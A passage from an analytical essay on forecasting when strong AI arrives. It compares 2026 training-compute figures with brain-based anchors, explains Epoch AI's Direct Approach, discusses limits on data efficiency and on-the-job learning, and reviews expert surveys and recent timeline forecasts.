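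These comparisons are between one forecast and later forecasts. When Alexander writes that 2052 was about twenty years too late, he is judging it by what people now expect. Even if strong AI arrived in the year a corrected model gives, that would not confirm the model's anchor, because different requirements can lead to the same year. With the prices and spending in the earlier example, a requirement of 10^31 FLOP and Cotra's slow algorithmic progress give a date of about 2035. A requirement 100,000 times larger, 10^36 FLOP, gives the same date if algorithms improve threefold every year.

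## What AI systems that do not copy the brain add to the evidence

Forecasters who start from the brain have to guess how its computation compares with a computer's. For tasks that AI systems can already do, they can use the amounts of computation it took to train those systems as a second set of upper bounds on how much is needed. Engineers built these systems without a theory of how the brain works.

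Language models are not fully independent of the brain as an example, because they first learn from text that people wrote. The bounds do not include what it took to produce that text.

### Training compute and a human lifetime

The largest training run on record produced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, estimates that the run took about 9.4×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI had earlier put the record at about 5×10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. It also found that the training compute of leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

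Cotra's unadjusted figure for a human lifetime was 10^24 FLOP, and Astra's training used about 940 times as much. The top of Carlsmith's range for the brain gives 10^26 FLOP for a lifetime, about a ninth of Astra's total. A lifetime involves more computation than Astra's training only on much higher estimates of the brain's computing, such as Dettmers's.

Cotra's other anchors assume the methods of 2020. If algorithms have tripled in efficiency every year since then, Astra's training run was equivalent to about 7×10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is well above her adjusted lifetime anchor of 10^28 FLOP, but less than a tenth of her short-horizon anchor of 10^31.

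The estimate of 9.4×10^26 FLOP for Astra is plausible given the hardware. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics chips at a site in Texas. If each chip performed 10^15 useful FLOP/s, 100,000 of them would take about 110 days to reach that total.

Estimates of this kind can still be far off. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI expects its most reliable figures to be right to within a factor of 3, and its most speculative ones only to within a factor of 31. It infers some estimates from models' test scores, so those estimates can't be used as evidence of how much compute such scores require. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, so they don't include Anthropic's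 Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

These totals also cover only the final training run. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and much of that pays for experiments. The usually quoted totals therefore leave out compute that now reflects part of the search difficulty.

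### Parameters and synapses

According to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters Astra has. Some developers do publish the number. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about 10^12 parameters. The brain has 100 to 1,000 times as many synapses, but parameters and synapses are different kinds of thing, so this ratio does not show how much AI systems must grow to match the brain.

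A parameter is a single number by which the network multiplies a signal. A synapse's strength may hold only about 5 bits of information, but the synapse's effect also varies with timing, chance and its position on the dendrite. An accurate model of one synapse might therefore need several parameters.

An artificial network can use one parameter many times. ResNet-152 uses each of its parameters about 80 times per photograph on average, mostly to look for the same small pattern in different parts of the image, while the visual cortex needs separate synapses for each part. A language model applies the same parameters to every word of a document. An artificial network might therefore need far fewer parameters than a brain needs synapses to do the same job. Nobody has worked out how many synapses one parameter is equivalent to, and the number probably differs from task to task.

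The number of parameters doesn't determine the compute needed to run a model either. Moonshot divided Kimi K2 into many smaller networks, and only about 32 billion parameters are active for each token (a word or a piece of one). At 2 FLOP per active parameter, a token takes about 6×10^10 FLOP. Writing 100 tokens a second, much faster than anyone talks, takes about 6×10^12 FLOP/s, plus some extra for processing earlier text. That is slightly below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. It is an upper bound only on the compute needed for Kimi K2's abilities, which fall well short of strong AI.

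### What the systems of late 2026 can do

Mathematics provides the clearest cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. Astra had also already helped to solve long-standing open problems. These are better evidence than the test score because they had no known answers that could leak into the training data. Sarma and colleagues note that training data have contained questions from widely used tests, and that systems often reach top scores on leading tests within two years.

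In software, Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article in a newsletter for AI engineers, describes a trial that used more than 20 billion tokens. Astra chose and trained other models, labelled data, and deployed and debugged whole systems. Enthusiasts with early access ran the trial, and it was not controlled. Epoch AI ran a controlled test of a narrower skill, in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Bogaart and colleagues explain that it worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

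The evidence from science is less direct. Biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools like AlphaFold, for tasks such as reading the literature, writing and programming. This shows that the models are useful to biologists, but not that they can do a biologist's job.

Astra's abilities are uneven. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that it set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task.

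One training run produced all these abilities, so 9.4×10^26 FLOP is an upper bound on the compute needed for each of them. The bound is probably loose, because Astra also learned to format legal documents and book appointments in the same run, and a system that only had to do mathematics would presumably need less.

### The Direct Approach

Forecasters have to extrapolate to get a bound for tasks that no AI system can do yet. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), working at Epoch AI, proposed a way to do this without input from biology in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. The method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, estimates how much compute it would take to train a language model to imitate human experts so well that another expert could not tell the difference.

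The method starts with a scaling law, a formula for how a model improves as it gets bigger and learns from more text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is its average surprise at the token that actually comes next, measured as −ln(probability). Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. Epoch AI took 306 and 411 as its central values for A and B, and 0.34 and 0.28 for α and β. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. If developers divide their compute between N and D in the best way, these values give

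loss − E ≈ 716 × (FLOP/6)^−0.154.

Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 30 per cent of the avoidable loss.

The avoidable loss measures how easily an ideal judge could tell the model from a person. This judge knows how likely each token would be if a person were writing, and how likely it would be if the model were. The average evidence the judge gets from each token equals the avoidable loss. If that loss is 0.0044, the judge needs about 400 tokens to become 90 per cent confident.

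Human judges are slower. Epoch AI's staff guessed, in an internal poll, that an expert needs about 53 times as many tokens as the ideal judge, which makes about 21,000 in this example. They also had to choose how long the imitation should hold up. They based this on scientific papers, because a system that could produce real science would transform the economy. An average paper is about 5,600 tokens long, but they used a wide range centred on about 21,000. Working backwards from 21,000 tokens, the avoidable loss has to fall to 0.0044, and the formula gives

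training compute ≈ 5×10^34 FLOP.

Epoch AI treats its results as a soft upper bound, because developers may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less computation than imitating people. To get something closer to a central estimate, it shrinks each value's distance from 10^25, measured in powers of ten, to five-sevenths of its original size, which reduces 5×10^34 to about 10^32.

### What carries the bound

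The central assumption is that a system nobody can distinguish from an expert is at least as competent as one. Barnett and Besiroglu illustrate this with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program must play at about grandmaster level, since nearly all games end sooner. But a program can also play extremely well without playing like a human, which is why the method gives an upper bound.

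The assumption works well for chess because a game consists entirely of its moves. It works less well for a scientific paper because most of the work happens before the writing. A model could imitate a paper's style perfectly and make up the experiment. A wrong sign in an equation barely changes the average loss but can ruin the result, and a judge who uses only a fiftieth of the available evidence might miss it. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for judges with special tools and unlimited time, but such judges would be closer to the ideal judge, which would raise the estimate.

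Because loss falls so slowly with compute, a tenfold change in the judge's slowness or in the required length changes the compute estimate by a factor of about three million. Barnett and Besiroglu put the slowness between about 10 and 290, a range that alone moves the central estimate between roughly 10^30 and 10^39 FLOP. They suggest measuring it by showing volunteers a text one word at a time and rewarding them for deciding quickly and accurately whether a person wrote it. This makes the method easier to test than an anchor based on evolution, but for now it is hardly more precise.

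The central estimate also extends the scaling law more than ten orders of magnitude beyond the training runs Hoffmann's team fitted it to, which used less than 10^24 FLOP. Taken literally, the formula implies about 2×10^15 parameters and 5×10^18 tokens of text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 3×10^14 tokens of usable public text, so the training run would need more than 10,000 times that amount.

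Astra's training run was about 50 million times smaller than the central estimate, and better algorithms since 2022 account for a factor of perhaps 100 of that gap. The bound therefore looks very loose for mathematics. Part of the reason is that developers now supplement imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct solutions even if they don't read like a mathematician's.

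### Learning from little data

People still learn language from far fewer words than language models do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many.

Children learn from sights and sounds as well as words. At about four characters per token, Kimi K2's training text amounts to 5×10^14 bits before compression, about as much as one retina sends to the brain in two and a half waking years. If sights and sounds teach a child much of what a language model has to learn from text, the gap between the child's data and the model's is much smaller than the gap in word counts. But children born blind also learn to talk, so vision cannot explain the whole difference.

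Some of the gap may come from how engineers usually train models. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text. On the organisers' language tests in the first year, the best entries beat some models trained on trillions of words, partly by training on the same text many times. These small models know very little about the world, though, so the result applies mainly to grammar and simple understanding.

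A trained system can learn a new task from much less data than its training required. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by experimenting. Astra scored 99.9 per cent. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted by OpenAI, said that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels. By this measure, it learned the games more efficiently than people did.

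That result weakens the claim that AI systems cannot learn quickly in unfamiliar settings. It doesn't show how well they would learn something that takes a person months, such as how a particular company works. It also suggests that the amount of text used in training shouldn't be compared with the amount a person needs to learn a new job, because the person also brings years of earlier learning and whatever evolution supplied.

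### Learning after training

Developers normally stop adjusting a model's parameters before they release it. Astra's knowledge ends in April 2026, so information about later events has to come from a search or from the user. Its context window, the text it can take into account at once, holds up to a million tokens, but nothing in that text changes its parameters.

Developers can train a released model further on new material, but neural networks tend to lose old skills as they gain new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers can avoid much of this by mixing old material with the new, which takes more computation. People learn continuously, without a separate training period.

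The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that AI systems' inability to learn on the job was the main obstacle to replacing human workers. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes were. On this view, a system that starts every job as a newcomer cannot match an employee who improves with practice, even if the system is very clever on the first day.

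Latent.Space reports that Astra stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single piece of work, which is some evidence that notes can do more than Patel expected. That is more than a thousand times its context window, so the system must have summarised or stored its earlier work. But staying coherent doesn't show that the system improves. A better test would be whether it does the job better after six months than in its first week, and how its improvement compares with a new employee's.

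### Tasks that are hard to check

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. A computer can run a program's tests or verify a proof with proof-checking software, but it has no such check for whether a research question was worth asking. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones.

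They base this partly on their own tests, in which AI agents had to carry out open-ended AI research and write it up. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. Leading machine learning conferences also reject about three-quarters of submissions, so rejection alone does not show that an agent is worse than a human researcher. But the reviewers do not seem to have found the decision difficult, and strong AI has to match people at this kind of work too.

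This result is more informative than another high score on a test with an answer key. It is also consistent with the weakness of the Direct Approach, since writing something that resembles a paper is easier than doing research worth publishing. The result applies only to the agents tested, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation regularly with better models.

### New ideas or more of the same

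Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that the field was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. His reason was that models generalise much worse than people do, and he did not expect a hundred times more compute to change that on its own. Sutton, who argued in 2019 that methods exploiting computing power keep outperforming others, is also doubtful about language models, because they learn from what people have written instead of from the consequences of their own actions.

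Others reply that researchers have heard this about every earlier limitation. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, more compute, power and data have consistently led to better performance. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander counts only two breaks in the trends so far. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and around 2024 developers began letting models use much more computation while answering a question. He does not think the second was the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind. On this view, learning on the job and judging open-ended work are engineering problems that developers can solve with longer memories, better graders and more varied training.

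Part of this dispute is about what counts as a new idea. Training models to reason at length before answering greatly improved their mathematics. This can be called a new use for more compute by those who expect scale to be enough, or a new idea by those who expect new ideas to be necessary. The two sides could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about which of them it supports.

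Kapoor and colleagues do not fit neatly into either camp. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and do not claim that current methods have reached a limit. They object that people measure progress mostly on tasks where success is easy to verify, then assume that progress on other tasks will follow. If agents built on the same methods began to produce research that reviewers accepted, that would be strong evidence that scale and engineering are enough. If reviewers kept rejecting the agents' research while scores on easily verified tasks kept rising, that would be evidence against this view.

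### Why success has not produced an agreed figure

If a developer built a system that everyone accepted as strong AI, its training compute would be an upper bound on the compute strong AI needs, but the minimum would still be unknown. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 was more capable than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but took less compute to train. If training continues to become three times as efficient every year, an ability that took 9.4×10^26 FLOP in 2026 will take about 10^25 in 2030.

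Such gains must have a limit, but nobody knows what it is, so Epoch AI had to assume one for its forecast. The middle of its range allows algorithms to become about 100,000 times more efficient than in 2023, a number that came from another internal poll. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is also dropping, and faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

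People also disagree about whether strong AI already exists. According to Axios, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. If he is right, strong AI takes at most about 10^27 FLOP to train, and Cotra's compute estimates for three brain-sized networks were all far too high. If strong AI must handle virtually all cognitive tasks, rejected research papers are a good reason to think he is wrong.

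Someone who considers open-ended research the decisive gap could still expect a larger training run to close it, and would put the requirement above 10^27. By Patel's standard, a system that wrote excellent papers would still fail if it did not learn on the job. If learning on the job requires a method that nobody has invented, there is no scaling law to extrapolate, and we cannot estimate the requirement from the training runs of 2026.

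## What experts say when asked, and why it does not settle the matter

People who want an estimate can ask specialists when there is no trend to extrapolate. A researcher's guess can draw on everything she knows about the field, including problems that no formula covers. But specialists are usually asked when strong AI will arrive, not how much it requires, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

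### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports what was then the largest survey of this kind. In October 2023 the survey team contacted researchers who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and offered them $50 to take part. Of the roughly 18,500 with working email addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) responded.

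Two of the questions are close to being about strong AI. One was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (1,714 usable answers). The other was when machines would be able to perform every occupation better and more cheaply (774 answers). For both, people were told to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

Each person gave three pairs of answers, each a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 per cent in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. These dates are often called medians, but they are not the answers of the middle respondent. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

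The team had asked the same questions before. For the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers responded.

| Year of survey | Every task, 10% chance by | Every task, 50% chance by | Every occupation, 10% chance by | Every occupation, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

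The gap of 69 years between tasks and occupations is strange, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains it. Before answering the question about all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations.

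Wording made a large difference even within the question about tasks. Half of the participants estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability, such as 50 per cent. The others estimated the probability for a given number of years. The first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34.

That difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the surveys of 2022 and 2023. The shift still seems real, because even the group with the later forecast in 2023 gave an earlier date than the combined forecast of 2022. But the 2047 date combines two quite different answers, and it is for something harder than strong AI. Strong AI has to match people at cognitive tasks, but it does not have to beat them at every task or cost less.

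### How the forecasts have aged

The same researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 39 narrower tasks. They gave even odds that AI could wire a new house within 17 years, prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal within 22, and solve a long-standing open problem within 27. Their examples of such problems included the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

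A forecast that gives a 50% chance of success within 27 years does not rule out success after three years. The expected order of the tasks is more revealing. Researchers expected AI to be able to wire a house ten years before it could solve a problem like this, and they were wrong about which was harder for a machine. Anyone who uses their dates to judge difficulty has to allow for such mistakes.

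More experience did not improve the forecasts much. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers expected such a problem to be solved around 2054. He also compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030, but it had reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

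Most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on employment or economic output by now. The forecasts that underestimated progress were mostly about test scores and company revenue, which are much easier to measure than general ability. Todd's comparison is a good reason to distrust the late dates in older surveys, but it does not show that the people who predict the earliest dates are right about strong AI.

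### The forecasts of late 2026

Several prominent forecasts are now much earlier. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues wrote for Google DeepMind that they were "highly uncertain" about dates but found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. In November 2026 their co-author Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65 per cent. Minimal AGI can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, had said in October that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

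The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the most detailed of these predictions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

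Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. They then extended several trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

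None of these methods uses an estimate of the brain's computing power. They are also quite fragile. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at less than 4 per cent, and the group could not establish why its model had been wrong. Some of the trends also rely on what AI developers report about their own work.

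The group's dates have moved both later and earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Kokotajlo, one of its members, moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), was only slightly earlier, and the jump followed in November. These changes followed news about AI companies and changes to the group's model.

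Other people also reconsidered after METR's estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel, who had doubted that AI could replace workers without learning on the job, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also writes that there are many sceptics. People who run AI companies or publish forecasts are not a cross-section of the field, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The big surveys are more representative, but they are older.

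### What brain specialists expect

Neuroscientists give much later dates when asked about copying a brain. In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists, some of them specialists in memory. About 70 per cent agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections. But the median participant gave only about a 40 per cent chance that anyone could, even in principle, read a memory from the structure of a preserved brain. The median was about the same for making a working emulation from a preserved brain.

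Their median dates for the first emulation were around 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The date for the worm is almost 60 years after White's team published the worm's wiring map, which fits how little researchers have achieved with the map alone. Individual answers varied widely, though, and knowing a lot about synapses may not make a neuroscientist any better than others at predicting the cost of scanning or computing. Someone could accept 2125 for a human emulation and still expect strong AI by 2030, because strong AI does not have to be a copy of a brain.

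For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad instead asked 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters, how likely it was that somebody would create a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median estimates, collected in February and March 2025, were 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. They warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider such systems likely or important.

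Strong AI does not have to be conscious, so these dates are not forecasts for strong AI. Participants thought brain simulations were the systems most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first system with that capacity to come from ordinary machine learning. A predicted date for the first such system therefore doesn't necessarily reflect how hard it is to copy a brain.

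### Why a date is not an estimate of complexity

Even a perfectly accurate date would not reveal what strong AI requires. If compute were the only obstacle, the wait would be

years = powers of ten still needed / powers of ten gained per year.

Suppose that the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP and that effective compute grows tenfold a year. Anna thinks strong AI needs 10^30 FLOP with today's algorithms, so she expects it in three years. Ben thinks it needs 10^33, a thousand times as much, but he also expects it in three years because he thinks AI will speed up research until effective compute grows a hundredfold a year. Carla agrees with Anna about the requirement but thinks governments will slow growth to tenfold every four years, so she expects to wait 12 years. Anna therefore agrees with Ben about the date but with Carla about the complexity.

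The growth rate depends on money and effort as well as technology. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. The researchers thought a smaller fall in the price of computing would have slowed progress the most, and less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least, but all five inputs had contributed substantially. Some researchers probably misunderstood the question, because suspiciously many answered that halving an input would have made no difference or stopped progress completely.

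Policy could change when strong AI arrives without changing what it requires. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow development, and if companies do so, the group's own forecast will be too early. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed also favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

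Some forecasters work out the requirement from a trend over time. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues estimated how quickly AI's help to programmers was growing and extended the trend to the point where a company would no longer need human programmers. They used the resulting date to set the amount of effective compute required in their model. This may be a sensible way to forecast, but a requirement derived this way is not independent evidence for the date.

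### What remains when people share a definition

Sarma and colleagues point out that part of the disagreement about AGI comes from definitions. For example, in early 2026 the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus was that AGI would arrive in about 2033, but the site's definition is easier to meet than many others because users need a result they can check.

People's forecasts also refer to different stages of AI development and use. An AI system may exist in a laboratory years before companies use it widely, and even longer before it changes the economy. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across manufacturing. So an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

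But most of the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey remains unexplained. Three mistakes by Sarma and colleagues make it look like a reasonable response to different definitions. They write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey told participants to ignore adoption. For the question about tasks, they substitute a much easier definition from another survey, which requires AI to do most jobs as well as a typical person. They also put the effect of wording within one definition at 10 to 15 years, while the survey found 17. Language models drafted most of their text and human researchers checked it, which may explain these mistakes.

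Sarma and colleagues also say that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They do not measure this, but two forecasting exercises illustrate it. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. In the AI Futures Project's November forecast, individual estimates range from 35 to 65 per cent, even though the forecasters share a definition, a model and the same evidence.

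According to Sarma and colleagues, the central disagreement is whether larger versions of current systems will be enough or whether researchers need fundamentally new methods. People also disagree about how much AI can speed up its own development. Better definitions cannot settle either question. Sarma and colleagues consider the possibility that the field has no shared standards for what counts as evidence, in which case more data might not settle these questions either.

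That may be too pessimistic for narrower questions. In a 2025 survey of experts, a quarter gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30 per cent. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem the following year. Mathematicians can check a proof, but we have no comparable test for whether a machine can match people at virtually everything.
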